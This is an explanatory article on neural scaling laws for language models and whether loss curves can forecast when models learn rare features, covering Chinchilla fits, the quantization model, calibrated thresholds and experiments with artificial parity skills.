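# Using neural scaling laws to predict when models learn rare features and capabilities

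## What does a neural scaling law predict, and what does it leave out?

A neural scaling law is an equation, fitted to experiments, that relates a neural network's average error to its size and the amount of data it trains on. For language models, the relation is regular enough that developers can train a series of small models, fit the equation to the models' errors, and use it to estimate the error of a much more expensive model before training it.

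The estimate is an average over all kinds of text. Many questions about a future model are narrower, such as whether it will know an obscure fact or do a kind of calculation that smaller models get wrong. These facts and calculations come up rarely in training text, and an equation for the average may contain no information about them.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The error at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. A probability of one in twenty gives an error of 3.0 nats, and a probability near one gives an error close to zero. The loss,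 L, is the mean of these errors over a large body of text. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms and report the loss in bits instead (one nat is 1.44 bits).

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, so C is roughly 6ND.

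### The fitted formula

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed power laws. With ample data, loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplied loss by 0.95. With a large enough model, loss was proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the dataset size. These equations imply that loss approaches zero as models grow, which cannot be right because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend would eventually have to flatten.

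The form now in general use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become and should correspond to the real unpredictability of the text. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the loss exponents α_N and α_D set how steeply they fall as N and D grow. If α_N is 0.35, doubling N removes about 21 percent of the parameter penalty, whether the model starts with a hundred million parameters or a hundred billion.

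Hoffmann and colleagues chose the five constants that minimized the total discrepancy, over all runs, between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. Their measure of discrepancy limits the influence of outlying runs. They started the search from many different points because a search from one point might settle on a poor solution. They reported α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. Loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in N would reduce it as much as the same percentage increase in D, so the best N grows as C^a, where a = α_D/(α_N + α_D). When the two exponents are similar, a is near one half, and parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan's results had suggested using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann's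 group tested its advice by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was four times larger and had used the same compute, on a wide range of tasks.

The advice has held up better than the published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the runs from the colors of a plot in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They obtained:

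L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected fit puts the data exponent at about 0.37, not 0.28. The original search stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of its lead authors later confirmed, and rounding the data exponent for publication added to the error. The corrected fit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis under further perturbations and also confirmed its guidance on compute.

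For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 nats. Of this, 1.82 is irreducible, 0.08 is the parameter penalty and 0.08 is the data penalty. On this fit, a larger model and a longer training run could together lower the loss by at most 0.16 nats.

Kaplan's exponents are not comparable to Hoffmann's, because Kaplan's describe how the whole loss declines and Hoffmann's describe only how the part above the floor, E, declines. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six models from Pythia, a public family of language models, with and without a floor, and leaving it out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

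Newer fits vary with the text and the experimental design. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) used 117 training runs on computer code. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) fitted ordinary transformers, the standard design for language models, as a baseline for studying models that reuse their layers. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted two large grids of runs, an existing one called Farseer and one of their own.

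| Fit | Runs | α_N | α_D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Web text | 0.076 | 0.095 | none |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Over 400 runs | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 of the same runs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | Computer code | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Educational web text | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.56 |
| Videau and colleagues | Farseer grid | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
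| Videau and colleagues | Their own grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.75 |

These exponents are fitted estimates, not constants of nature. The formula adds the two penalties together, but Videau and colleagues found that extra data helps a larger model more than this allows. The fitting also leaves the constants quite uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, the alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for a given loss. Imperfect searching explains only some of that spread.

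### Features, skills and what counts as rare

A feature is a property of the input that a model can represent internally and use in prediction, such as the text being in Portuguese or a bracket still being open. A fact is a single piece of knowledge, like the birthplace of a minor composer. A skill is a procedure that works on many inputs. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =", where memorizing answers becomes impractical once the numbers are large enough and the model has to do arithmetic. A capability is something a model can do on a test. It may depend on many features, facts and skills at once, which is one reason capabilities are harder to forecast than single facts.

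The frequency of any of these, written p, is the share of training tokens on which it helps prediction. This is usually much lower than the share of text that mentions the subject. The composer's name may appear in thousands of documents, but knowing the birthplace helps only at the few positions where it comes next. Multiplying p by D gives the expected number of uses in training. A feature is rare if its p is low, but it can still have thousands of training examples. If p is one in 100 million, the feature would come up about 14,000 times in Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, and about 50 times in a run of 5 billion tokens, the shortest in Hoffmann's experiments.

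Word counts show how such frequencies tend to be distributed. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word in a language is roughly proportional to 1/k. If the most common word made up 6 percent of a text, the tenth would make up about 0.6 percent and the ten-thousandth about 0.0006 percent. The general form is a power law, p_k proportional to k^(−s), where p_k is the frequency at rank k and the frequency exponent s sets how quickly frequency falls with rank. For words, s is close to 1.

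Pairs of neighboring tokens have an even longer tail. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports about 130 million distinct pairs in a sample of about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Their frequencies roughly followed a power law with two segments. Only about 33 million of the pairs occurred more than five times, so about three quarters had a frequency of one in 2 billion or less. Token pairs are not features in the full sense, but if features are distributed similarly, most of what a model could learn from its training text is rare.

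A model also has limited room to represent features. Its width m is the number of dimensions in its internal representation, but models appear to represent more than m features by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference between features, and theories differ on whether a model with more features than dimensions drops the rare ones or keeps them all with some loss of accuracy.

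The forecasting problem is to find the smallest model size N and the smallest dataset size D at which a model learns a feature of frequency p. These values are the feature's acquisition thresholds. There are two because a model may miss a feature for lack of capacity or for lack of examples, and more of one does not necessarily make up for a shortage of the other. The forecaster must also define "learned", for instance as achieving at least half of the reduction in error that the feature makes possible.

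### Why average loss cannot reveal a rare feature

Suppose a feature helps on one token in 100 million, and on each of those tokens it raises the probability of the correct answer from one in twenty to near certainty. It lowers the loss on each of those tokens by about 3 nats, but it lowers the mean loss by only about 3 divided by 100 million, or 0.00000003 nats.

Published fits are nowhere near that precise. Videau and colleagues found that, on their own grid, the standard formula missed held-out runs by an average of 0.81 percent, even for models within the range of sizes used in the fit. At a loss of 1.75 nats, the floor in that fit, this error is 0.014 nats, nearly half a million times the effect of the feature. Their improved formula reduced the error to 0.33 percent, which is still almost 200,000 times the feature's effect. Ordinary details of training also change the loss by more than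 the feature does. In work by Schwethelm and colleagues, a slightly unsuitable learning rate, the setting for how far each training step moves the parameters, raised the loss by just under 0.005 nats, which they considered small enough to accept.

The smooth trend also hides the feature. At Chinchilla's scale, the corrected formula predicts that adding roughly 74,000 parameters to a 70-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by 0.00000003 nats. No one would notice so small a difference or be able to tell from the loss alone whether it came from a newly learned fact or a slight general improvement.

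Test sets add a further difficulty because they are much smaller than training sets. Michaud's group measured the loss of Pythia models on a sample of about 10 million tokens, after the models had trained on about 300 billion. The table shows how often features of different frequencies are expected to be used in the training set and the sample, and how much the mean loss falls if a feature lowers the loss by 3 nats each time it is used.

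| Frequency p | Uses in 300 billion training tokens | Uses in 10 million test tokens | Fall in mean loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 million | 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 1 million | 300,000 | 10 | 0.000003 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.00000003 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 | 0.001 | 0.0000000003 |

A model could encounter the feature in the third row 3,000 times in training and learn it perfectly, but a test of this size would most likely contain no tokens on which the feature mattered. Even the feature in the first row, which is not rare by most standards, changes the mean loss by much less than the error of the fit. A feature that lowers the loss by 3 nats per use would have to help on about one token in 200 for its effect to match an error of 0.014 nats.

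Loss is a single number for each model, and many different changes can produce the same fall, so larger test sets and better formulas would not be enough to show which features a model has learned. For example, loss would fall by 0.0000003 nats if a model fully learned ten features, each with a frequency of one in 100 million, and each reduced loss by 3 nats per use. It would fall by the same amount if the model partly learned a hundred such features and each reduced loss by 0.3 nats per use, or if a single common feature, used on one token in 10,000, improved by 0.003 nats per use. A forecaster interested in one particular rare feature would draw different conclusions in the three cases, but the loss curve is identical in all of them. In real text, several features also seem to contribute to predicting a single token. When Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across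 Pythia models of increasing size, most tokens improved at several scales.

Researchers who already know which feature they care about can avoid the averaging by measuring the loss only on tokens where that feature matters. On those tokens, the effect is the full 3 nats. This measurement shows whether an existing model has learned the feature. To predict whether a larger model will learn it, researchers need to see partial progress in smaller models that they can extrapolate. If the feature appears abruptly, there may be no such progress.

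A forecast therefore needs a theory that connects the loss curve to the underlying features, but the available theories disagree about whether the two are connected. Michaud's group proposes that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge in order of frequency. The loss exponents would then reflect the frequency exponent s, and the curve would contain information about what models learn next. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that general properties of the models and their training fix both loss exponents at about one third across a wide range of feature frequencies. It reports good agreement with the Farseer runs. Videau's group fitted the same runs with the exponents left free and obtained 0.27 and 0.24. If Liu and Gore are right, we can infer almost nothing from the steepness of a loss curve about how common or rare the underlying features are.

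## How could a loss curve show when a rare feature will be learned?

A loss curve can contain information about rare features only if their frequencies affect its shape. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) worked out this connection for a learner that simply memorizes. Michaud and colleagues then extended the idea to neural networks with a limited number of parameters. Their equations can be used to calculate a loss curve from feature frequencies or, working backwards, to find the scale at which a model should learn a feature of a given frequency.

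### A learner that memorizes

Hutter's learner sorts items into classes, and each item has one feature, such as a particular word. The first time a feature appears, the learner stores the correct class and then recalls it without error whenever the feature appears again. It has unlimited memory but does not generalize, so it fails on every feature that has not yet appeared.

A feature of frequency p is absent from a single example with probability 1 − p, and from D independent examples with probability (1 − p)^D. For a rare feature, this is approximately e^(−pD), where pD is the expected number of appearances. A learner that needs to see the feature only once has about a 10 percent chance of knowing it at pD = 0.1, 63 percent at pD = 1 and 95 percent at pD = 3. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million examples, these values correspond to training on 10 million, 100 million and 300 million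 examples.

The learner's average error is the probability that the next example contains a feature it has never seen, which is the sum of p_k e^(−p_k D) over all features. Features much more common than 1/D add almost nothing to this sum, because the learner has almost certainly seen them. The remaining error comes from features with frequencies around 1/D and below, and this boundary moves toward rarer features as D grows. If p_k is proportional to k^(−s), with s greater than 1, the error falls as D^(−(s−1)/s). The loss exponent is therefore 0.5 when s is 2 and about 0.09 when s is 1.1.

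The error can follow a power law even when the feature frequencies do not. Hutter showed that frequencies that fall exponentially with rank also produce a power law in the error, with an exponent of 1. The data exponents of language models are well below 1, which in this theory suggests power-law frequencies. Real lists of features are finite, however. When Hutter applied the theory to the first 20,469 words of a book, a power law described the error reasonably well for moderate amounts of data. With more data, the error fell faster than the fit because few new words remained.

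Chance also strongly affects when any single feature is learned. The learner needs 58 times as much data for a 95 percent chance of knowing a feature as for a 5 percent chance, so even someone who knew p exactly could forecast only roughly when it would be learned. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. He did not consider model size, and he left open whether the formula for the exponent holds for other learners.

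### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues replace Hutter's features with quanta, which are indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill. They assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and that its loss depends only on which quanta it has. They also assume that models acquire quanta in order of usefulness, so a larger model or dataset adds more quanta from the same list, and that the frequencies with which quanta help prediction follow a power law.

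The derivation starts by ranking the quanta and giving the k-th a frequency of p_k = k^(−s)/ζ(s). The constant ζ(s) is the sum of k^(−s) over all ranks and makes the frequencies add up to 1. Each token depends on one quantum only. On that token, a model without the quantum has a loss of b, and a model with it has a lower loss of a. The mean loss of a model with the first n quanta is then:

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

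The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that depend on quanta the model lacks. It is approximately n^(−(s−1))/((s−1)ζ(s)), so the loss above the floor a falls as a power of n. If s is 1.35, that share is about 7 percent for a model with the first thousand quanta and about 0.7 percent for a model with the first million.

With ample data, the number of parameters limits n. If each quantum takes up c parameters, n is N/c, and the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−(s−1)). Therefore:

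α_N = s − 1

With ample parameters, the data limits n. Suppose that a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A dataset of D tokens contains about p_k D examples of the k-th quantum, so the model learns every quantum for which p_k D is at least τ. Since p_k falls as k^(−s), the rank of the last quantum it learns is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/s). Putting this in place of n gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−(s−1)/s), and therefore:

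α_D = (s − 1)/s

This is the same exponent that Hutter found. It is smaller than α_N because each further quantum takes the same number of parameters but needs a larger dataset than the last. Requiring τ examples instead of one leaves the exponent unchanged and makes chance less important. If τ is 800 and the examples occur independently, the probability of having enough rises from 5 to 95 percent as the expected number goes from about 755 to 850. This is an increase of about 12 percent in the expected number, whereas Hutter's learner needs a 58-fold increase for the same rise in probability.

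When a model sees each token only once, training time, rather than a shortage of distinct examples, may limit what it learns. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p, which leads to the same exponent.

The derivation also assumes that lacking a rare quantum raises the loss, each time it is needed, by as much as lacking a common one. Michaud's group also considered a case where a model without the quantum can do no better than predict the token from its overall frequency. Its loss on the token is then −log p_k, so missing a rarer quantum adds more loss. The total loss still approximately follows a power law, but a logarithmic factor makes the curve shallower. With s = 1.35 and 10,000 quanta learned, the slope would be about 0.27 instead of s − 1 = 0.35. Estimating s by adding 1 to the measured slope would therefore underestimate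 how quickly frequency falls with rank.

### From frequency to acquisition thresholds

Solving the same equations for D and N gives the two acquisition thresholds of a quantum with frequency p:

D* = τ/p

N* = c × (ζ(s)p)^(−1/s)

D* is the dataset size at which the expected number of examples reaches τ. In the second equation, (ζ(s)p)^(−1/s) is the quantum's rank, which is also the number of quanta the model must have room for. N* is therefore proportional to p^(−1/s), and the loss curve's exponent, α_N, gives s = α_N + 1.

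The table shows how much more data and how many more parameters a model needs to learn a feature rarer than one it has just learned. The two parameter columns use exponents close to those of the corrected Chinchilla fit and of Kaplan's fit.

| How much rarer | Data | Parameters, α_N = 0.35 | Parameters, α_N = 0.076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 5.5 times | 8.5 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 30 times | 72 times |
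| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 170 times | 610 times |

A model learns the feature only if it passes both thresholds. Because training compute is roughly 6ND, a feature ten times rarer requires about 55 times the compute if α_N is 0.35. The first parameter column is more appropriate because the quantization model's α_N, unlike Kaplan's exponent, describes only the loss above the floor.

The loss curve matters only for the forecast of N*. D* does not depend on s, and the forecast that a feature ten times rarer needs ten times the data comes entirely from the assumption that every quantum needs the same number of examples. For N*, the two exponents in the table give similar answers for a feature ten times rarer, but their answers differ by a factor of nearly four for a feature a thousand times rarer.

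### Why the forecast needs calibration

The table only compares one feature with another. Predicting the dataset or model size at which a feature will be learned also requires τ, the number of examples needed per quantum, and c, the number of parameters needed per quantum. A fitted scaling law does not determine either value. In the quantization model, the constant A in the parameter penalty, A/N^α_N, equals (b − a)c^(α_N)/(α_N ζ(s)). The same value of A could therefore come from quanta that each need many parameters and lower the loss a little, or from quanta that each need few parameters and lower it a lot.

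The number of quanta that fit in Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters depends heavily on how much each one lowers the loss. In the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, A is 482. With that value, if having a quantum lowers the loss by 1 nat per use, each quantum takes up about 90 million parameters, and Chinchilla has room for about 800. If it lowers the loss by 6 nats per use, each quantum takes up about 500,000 parameters, and Chinchilla has room for about 135,000.

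If each use of a quantum saves 3 nats and s is taken from the data exponent, the data penalty, B/D^α_D, implies that a model needs about 58 million examples of each quantum (τ), which is hard to believe. B is also uncertain, since Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The fitted constants are therefore not a reliable way to work out how many times a model must encounter a particular fact.

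A forecaster can instead calibrate the model on features that smaller models have already learned. If a feature of frequency p_0 has known thresholds D_0 and N_0, the thresholds for a feature of frequency p are:

D* = D_0 × (p_0/p)

N* = N_0 × (p_0/p)^(1/s)

The unknown τ and c cancel out. Suppose small models learn a feature with a frequency of one in a million once they have 100 million parameters and 1 billion training tokens, so τ is 1,000. With α_N = 0.35, a feature with a frequency of one in 100 million should need 100 billion tokens and about 3 billion parameters.

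The constants cancel only if they are the same for both features. Facts about birthplaces might calibrate a forecast about other birthplaces, but there is no obvious reason why learning to add four-digit numbers should take the same number of examples. Calibrating on several features would help detect such differences. If the model is right, a graph of log D* against log p is a straight line with slope −1, and a graph of log N* against log p is a straight line with slope −1/s. Wide scatter around these lines would mean that τ and c vary from one feature to another.

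Architecture may also affect when a feature is learned. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) restates the quantization model with a separate resource requirement for each task. The learner takes the tasks it has enough data for and learns them in order of frequency until it runs out of parameters. The paper uses this version to explain why more expressive architectures, which can carry out a wider range of computations, could scale better. If that explanation is right, thresholds measured on one architecture would not necessarily apply to another.

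### Experiments with artificial skills

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, a problem whose dataset they built to have separate skills of known frequency. Each input starts with 500 control bits, only one of which is on, and that bit identifies one of 500 subtasks. The next 100 bits are task bits, each randomly set to 0 or 1. Each subtask has its own set of three task bits, and the correct answer is their parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even.

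Parity suits the theory because a network that has identified only two of the three bits can still do no better than guess. The researchers set s to 1.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. They trained networks with a single hidden layer, varying its width from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

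The mean loss fell smoothly, following a power law, but the loss on individual subtasks stayed flat until the network or dataset was large enough, then dropped. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when Michaud's group varied the network's width than when it varied the amount of data, possibly because the parameters' random starting values influenced which subtasks a network learned.

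The exponents only partly matched the predictions. The number of training steps needed to learn a subtask was proportional to p^(−0.81), whereas the theory predicted p^(−1). A subtask ten times rarer therefore took about 6.5 times as many steps. The loss also fell faster during training than expected, with an exponent of about 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29. Estimating s from that curve with the theory would give 1.8 instead of the true value of 1.4, which is a large error for a dataset designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

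The loss also fell faster with dataset size than the theory predicted, at least when s was close to 1. The number of subtasks learned was closer to the prediction, approximately proportional to D^(1/s). Michaud and colleagues think the discrepancy arose because they recorded each network's loss when the mean test loss was lowest. Some networks would have learned more subtasks after that point. Training choices like this can therefore change the slope of a loss curve without changing the skills' frequencies.

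Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, used the same kind of dataset to test a calibrated forecast. They began with a mathematical model in which the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. As either number increases, the other grows faster, so a skill's strength stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and then levels off. Rarer skills rise later, after a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the skill's frequency.

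A real network also has to discover which bits matter. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by adding one constant for each resource, fitted to a network trained on a single skill. They found that learning a skill took about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. They then used these values, without further adjustment, to predict how a network would learn five skills with a frequency exponent of 1.6. The first skill appeared 13 times as often as the fifth. If a skill takes 800 examples to learn, the network should learn the first from a dataset of about 1,350 examples and the fifth from one of about 17,700.

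The predictions roughly matched the points at which the network learned each skill, whether the researchers varied training time, data or width. But according to the formula, a network with half the required examples should have reached 29 percent of a skill's full strength. Networks with few examples of a skill made less progress than that formula predicted, then improved more abruptly. Nam and colleagues speculate that the network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the more common skills. If language models do the same, small models will show little sign that they are about to learn a rare feature.

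The results for width varied considerably between runs, because a small network sometimes used its neurons for a rarer skill and missed a more common one. A forecast might therefore be wrong for an individual model even if it was right on average. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five skills and found that the time at which each skill appeared was proportional to 1/p, as predicted. They did not test the transformer's thresholds for data or parameters.

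These experiments show that calibration can work when the skills are equally difficult, do not overlap and have known frequencies within a small range. A forecast for a language model might have to extend from a feature that occurs once in a million tokens to one that occurs once in a billion, and the skills might differ in difficulty, overlap or have unknown frequencies. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) uses more realistic parity tasks that build on one another, but it does not test its framework on natural language or large language models.

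### Testing the relation between the two exponents

The quantization model makes one prediction that needs no calibration. Both loss exponents depend only on s, so either one determines the other:

α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N)

The table compares this prediction with the fits from the previous section.

| Fit | α_N | Predicted α_D | Fitted α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
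| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer grid | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Videau and colleagues, own grid | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The predicted value is too low in every row except the one for computer code. The model also requires α_D to be smaller than α_N, but α_D is larger in three of the seven fits.

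When Michaud and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, they had only the original Chinchilla exponents, which were slightly closer to the quantization model's prediction than to the rule α_D = α_N that some other theories propose. The corrected fit is closer to the rule, differing from it by 0.02 and from the quantization model's prediction by 0.11. Michaud's group had also looked at exponents from a range of older studies and considered them too inconsistent to support or contradict the model.

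The discrepancy affects forecasts. The corrected fit gives an s of 1.35 from its parameter exponent and 1.58 from its data exponent. To learn a feature a thousand times rarer, a model would need about 170 times as many parameters under the first value and about 80 times as many under the second. A forecaster would have no principled way to choose between the two values.

The optimal division of compute provides a related check. In the quantization model, a compute budget is best spent so that parameters and training data run out at the same quantum, which means the best N grows as C^(1/(1+s)). With s = 1.35, the best model for a thousand times more compute would be about 19 times larger. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives about 35 times larger.

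None of this refutes the quantization model outright, because the fitted exponents depend on the formula used. The Chinchilla formula has separate penalties for limited parameters and limited data, whereas in the quantization model only the scarcer of the two determines the number of quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a smoother version of the quantization model in which parameters and unique training data jointly limit the number of quanta, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much data is available.

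The improved formula from Videau and colleagues also links parameters and data. On the Farseer runs, it reduced the average error from 1.48 to 0.47 percent for models larger than those used in the fit, and from 1.98 to 0.88 percent for longer training runs. These results are compatible with parameters and data limiting the same underlying quantity, but that quantity need not be a number of quanta.

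### Doubts about the hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete. Their hypothesis can explain tokens that improve at several scales if many quanta contribute to each one, but they acknowledged that describing learning as smooth might be simpler. If learning is smooth, there is no sharp threshold at which a model acquires a rare feature, and a forecast would have to give the expected performance at each scale.

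They also pointed out that larger networks learn more from the same data, but their model uses the same τ for networks of every size. If a large model needs fewer examples, a τ measured on small models will be too high, and the large model will learn the feature earlier than forecast. Some quanta may also depend on others, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order in which they are learned.

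Other theories explain the slope of the loss curve without quanta. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts that α_D = γ/(2β), where γ and β are exponents measured from the statistics of the text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* questions the more general idea that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. If either paper is right, or if Liu and Gore are, the loss curve may provide no estimate of s.

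Michaud's January 2026 essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* argues that no clean experiment could falsify the hypothesis. An improvement that looks gradual might consist of many small quanta, and a feature that appears too early or too late might need an unusual number of examples or parameters. Unequal savings in loss could explain a mismatch between the exponents. Measuring s directly would rule out some of these explanations, but the group's attempt, which clustered a model's gradients, was too imprecise to be conclusive.

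A calibrated forecast is easier to test than the hypothesis that quanta exist. Researchers could choose features of known frequency, measure the thresholds at which small models learn the common ones, and publish predictions for the rare ones before training a larger model. If the predictions failed, the quantization model would be a poor way to forecast when those features are learned, even if quanta exist.

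## Does frequency alone decide what a model learns next?

In the quantization model, networks learn features in order of frequency because every feature is equally useful each time it comes up and needs the same number of examples. The parity experiments had both properties by design. Features of real text differ in how much they improve a prediction, how hard they are to learn and which other features they build on. Any of these differences could change the order, and a forecast based on frequency alone would then be wrong even if the measured frequencies were exact.

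In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a different rule for the order in which models learn tasks. They derived it for a simple network, showed how training can prevent small networks from learning rare tasks, and then looked for the same effects in language models.

### Ranking features by utility

The simple network learns a mixture of regression tasks, each of which involves predicting several numbers from a random input. The input has many independent directions, and each task depends on its own set of them, called its features. The network compresses the input to m numbers, where m is its width, and then computes the answer with a separate output layer for each task. All the tasks share these m numbers, so the network has room for m features in total.

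Each feature explains a certain amount of the variance in its task's answers, written λ. Without the feature, the network's squared error on that task is larger by λ on average. If the task makes up a share p of the examples, the missing feature adds p × λ to the mean error. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility:

u = p × λ

The mean error is provably lowest when the network keeps the m features with the highest utility. A wider network keeps the same features and adds those with the next-highest utility.

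Suppose a network learns two tasks, and the j-th feature of each task explains a variance of 1/j². The common task makes up 99 percent of the examples and the rare task 1 percent. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or 0.0122, and its tenth 0.0099. A network of width 9 therefore learns only the common task, and a network of width 10 also learns the rare task's first feature. If the rare task makes up only 0.1 percent of the examples, 31 features of the common task come first, and the network needs a width of 32 to learn the rare task's first feature.

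| Rare task's share of examples | Width at which its first feature enters | Width needed to explain 90 percent of its variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 | 65 |
| 0.1 percent | 32 | 195 |

The rare task's first feature explains 61 percent of its variance, and the network needs six features to explain 90 percent, so the task, unlike a quantum, has no single threshold.

The width at which the rare task enters also depends on the common task. If the common task had only one feature, the rare task would enter at width 2, whether it made up 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the examples. The same task could therefore enter at different widths in two training sets where it was equally frequent.

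Under this rule, a network can also learn a rarer task before a more common one. For example, one task might make up 95 percent of the examples and spread its variance evenly over 100 features, while another makes up 5 percent and has only one feature. If both tasks have a total variance of 1, each feature of the common task has a utility of 0.0095, and the rare task's feature has a utility of 0.05. The network therefore learns the rare task first, even though the other task is 19 times as common.

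The proof covers linear networks and squared error, not language models. For a language model, the closest equivalent of utility would be a feature's frequency times the number of nats it saves per use. The model would then learn a feature that saves 3 nats on one token in 100 million before one that saves 0.1 nats on one token in 10 million.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The error on each task matched the prediction. In the simplest version, every task had a single feature, so the k-th most common task should have appeared at width k, and the measured widths agreed almost perfectly across 17 width settings from 1 to 64. In another version, the most common task needed two features to explain 90 percent of its variance and the rarest needed twelve. Utility still predicted the error on each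 task, but frequency no longer predicted the order in which features entered. The third feature of the rarest task came before some of the later features of more common tasks.

The rule implies that the loss exponent for width can depend on the variances within tasks as well as on task frequencies, a consequence that Huang and colleagues do not derive. Suppose task frequencies fall as k^(−s) and the variances within each task fall as j^(−v), with s and v both above 1 and not equal. If all the features are ranked together by utility, their utilities fall as a power of rank whose exponent is the smaller of s and v. The loss exponent for width is that number minus 1. If s is 2 and v is 1.35, the loss exponent is 0.35, and someone using the quantization model would wrongly conclude that s is 1.35.

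Despite this mistake, the calibrated forecast would still work if the forecaster used utility instead of frequency, because the rank of a feature with utility u would still be proportional to u^(−1/(α + 1)), where α is the measured loss exponent for width. But measuring utility requires knowing how much a feature improves predictions as well as how often it occurs. The forecast would also give a width instead of a number of parameters. In a transformer of fixed depth, the number of parameters grows almost as fast as the square of the width.

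### How small networks lose what they learn

The utility rule describes the best network of a given width, but training might not find that network. In one experiment, the rarest task supplied only 0.25 percent of the examples, so almost every update came from other tasks.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single neuron and two tasks that need perpendicular features. The neuron can point in only one direction, at an angle θ from the common task's feature. Each common-task example turns the neuron toward that feature, and each rare-task example turns it away. When θ is small, each common-task update multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. After G such updates in a row, θ is about e^(−2ηG) times its original value.

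With η = 0.001, the neuron keeps 82 percent of the angle after 100 common-task updates and 14 percent after 1,000. If 1,000 updates separate one rare example from the next, the neuron starts almost from the beginning each time. This is interference in the gradient updates, in which training on one task undoes what the network learned from another. In a simulation with two neurons, each neuron specialized in one task and the interference disappeared, even though 90 percent of the examples came from the common task.

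Wider networks have less of this interference because they leave less of the common tasks' variance unexplained, and only unexplained variance produces updates. The combined gradient of the common tasks has an upper limit proportional to the square root of their unexplained variance. If a wider network cuts that variance by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of 10, and updates from the common tasks do less damage to a partly learned rare feature.

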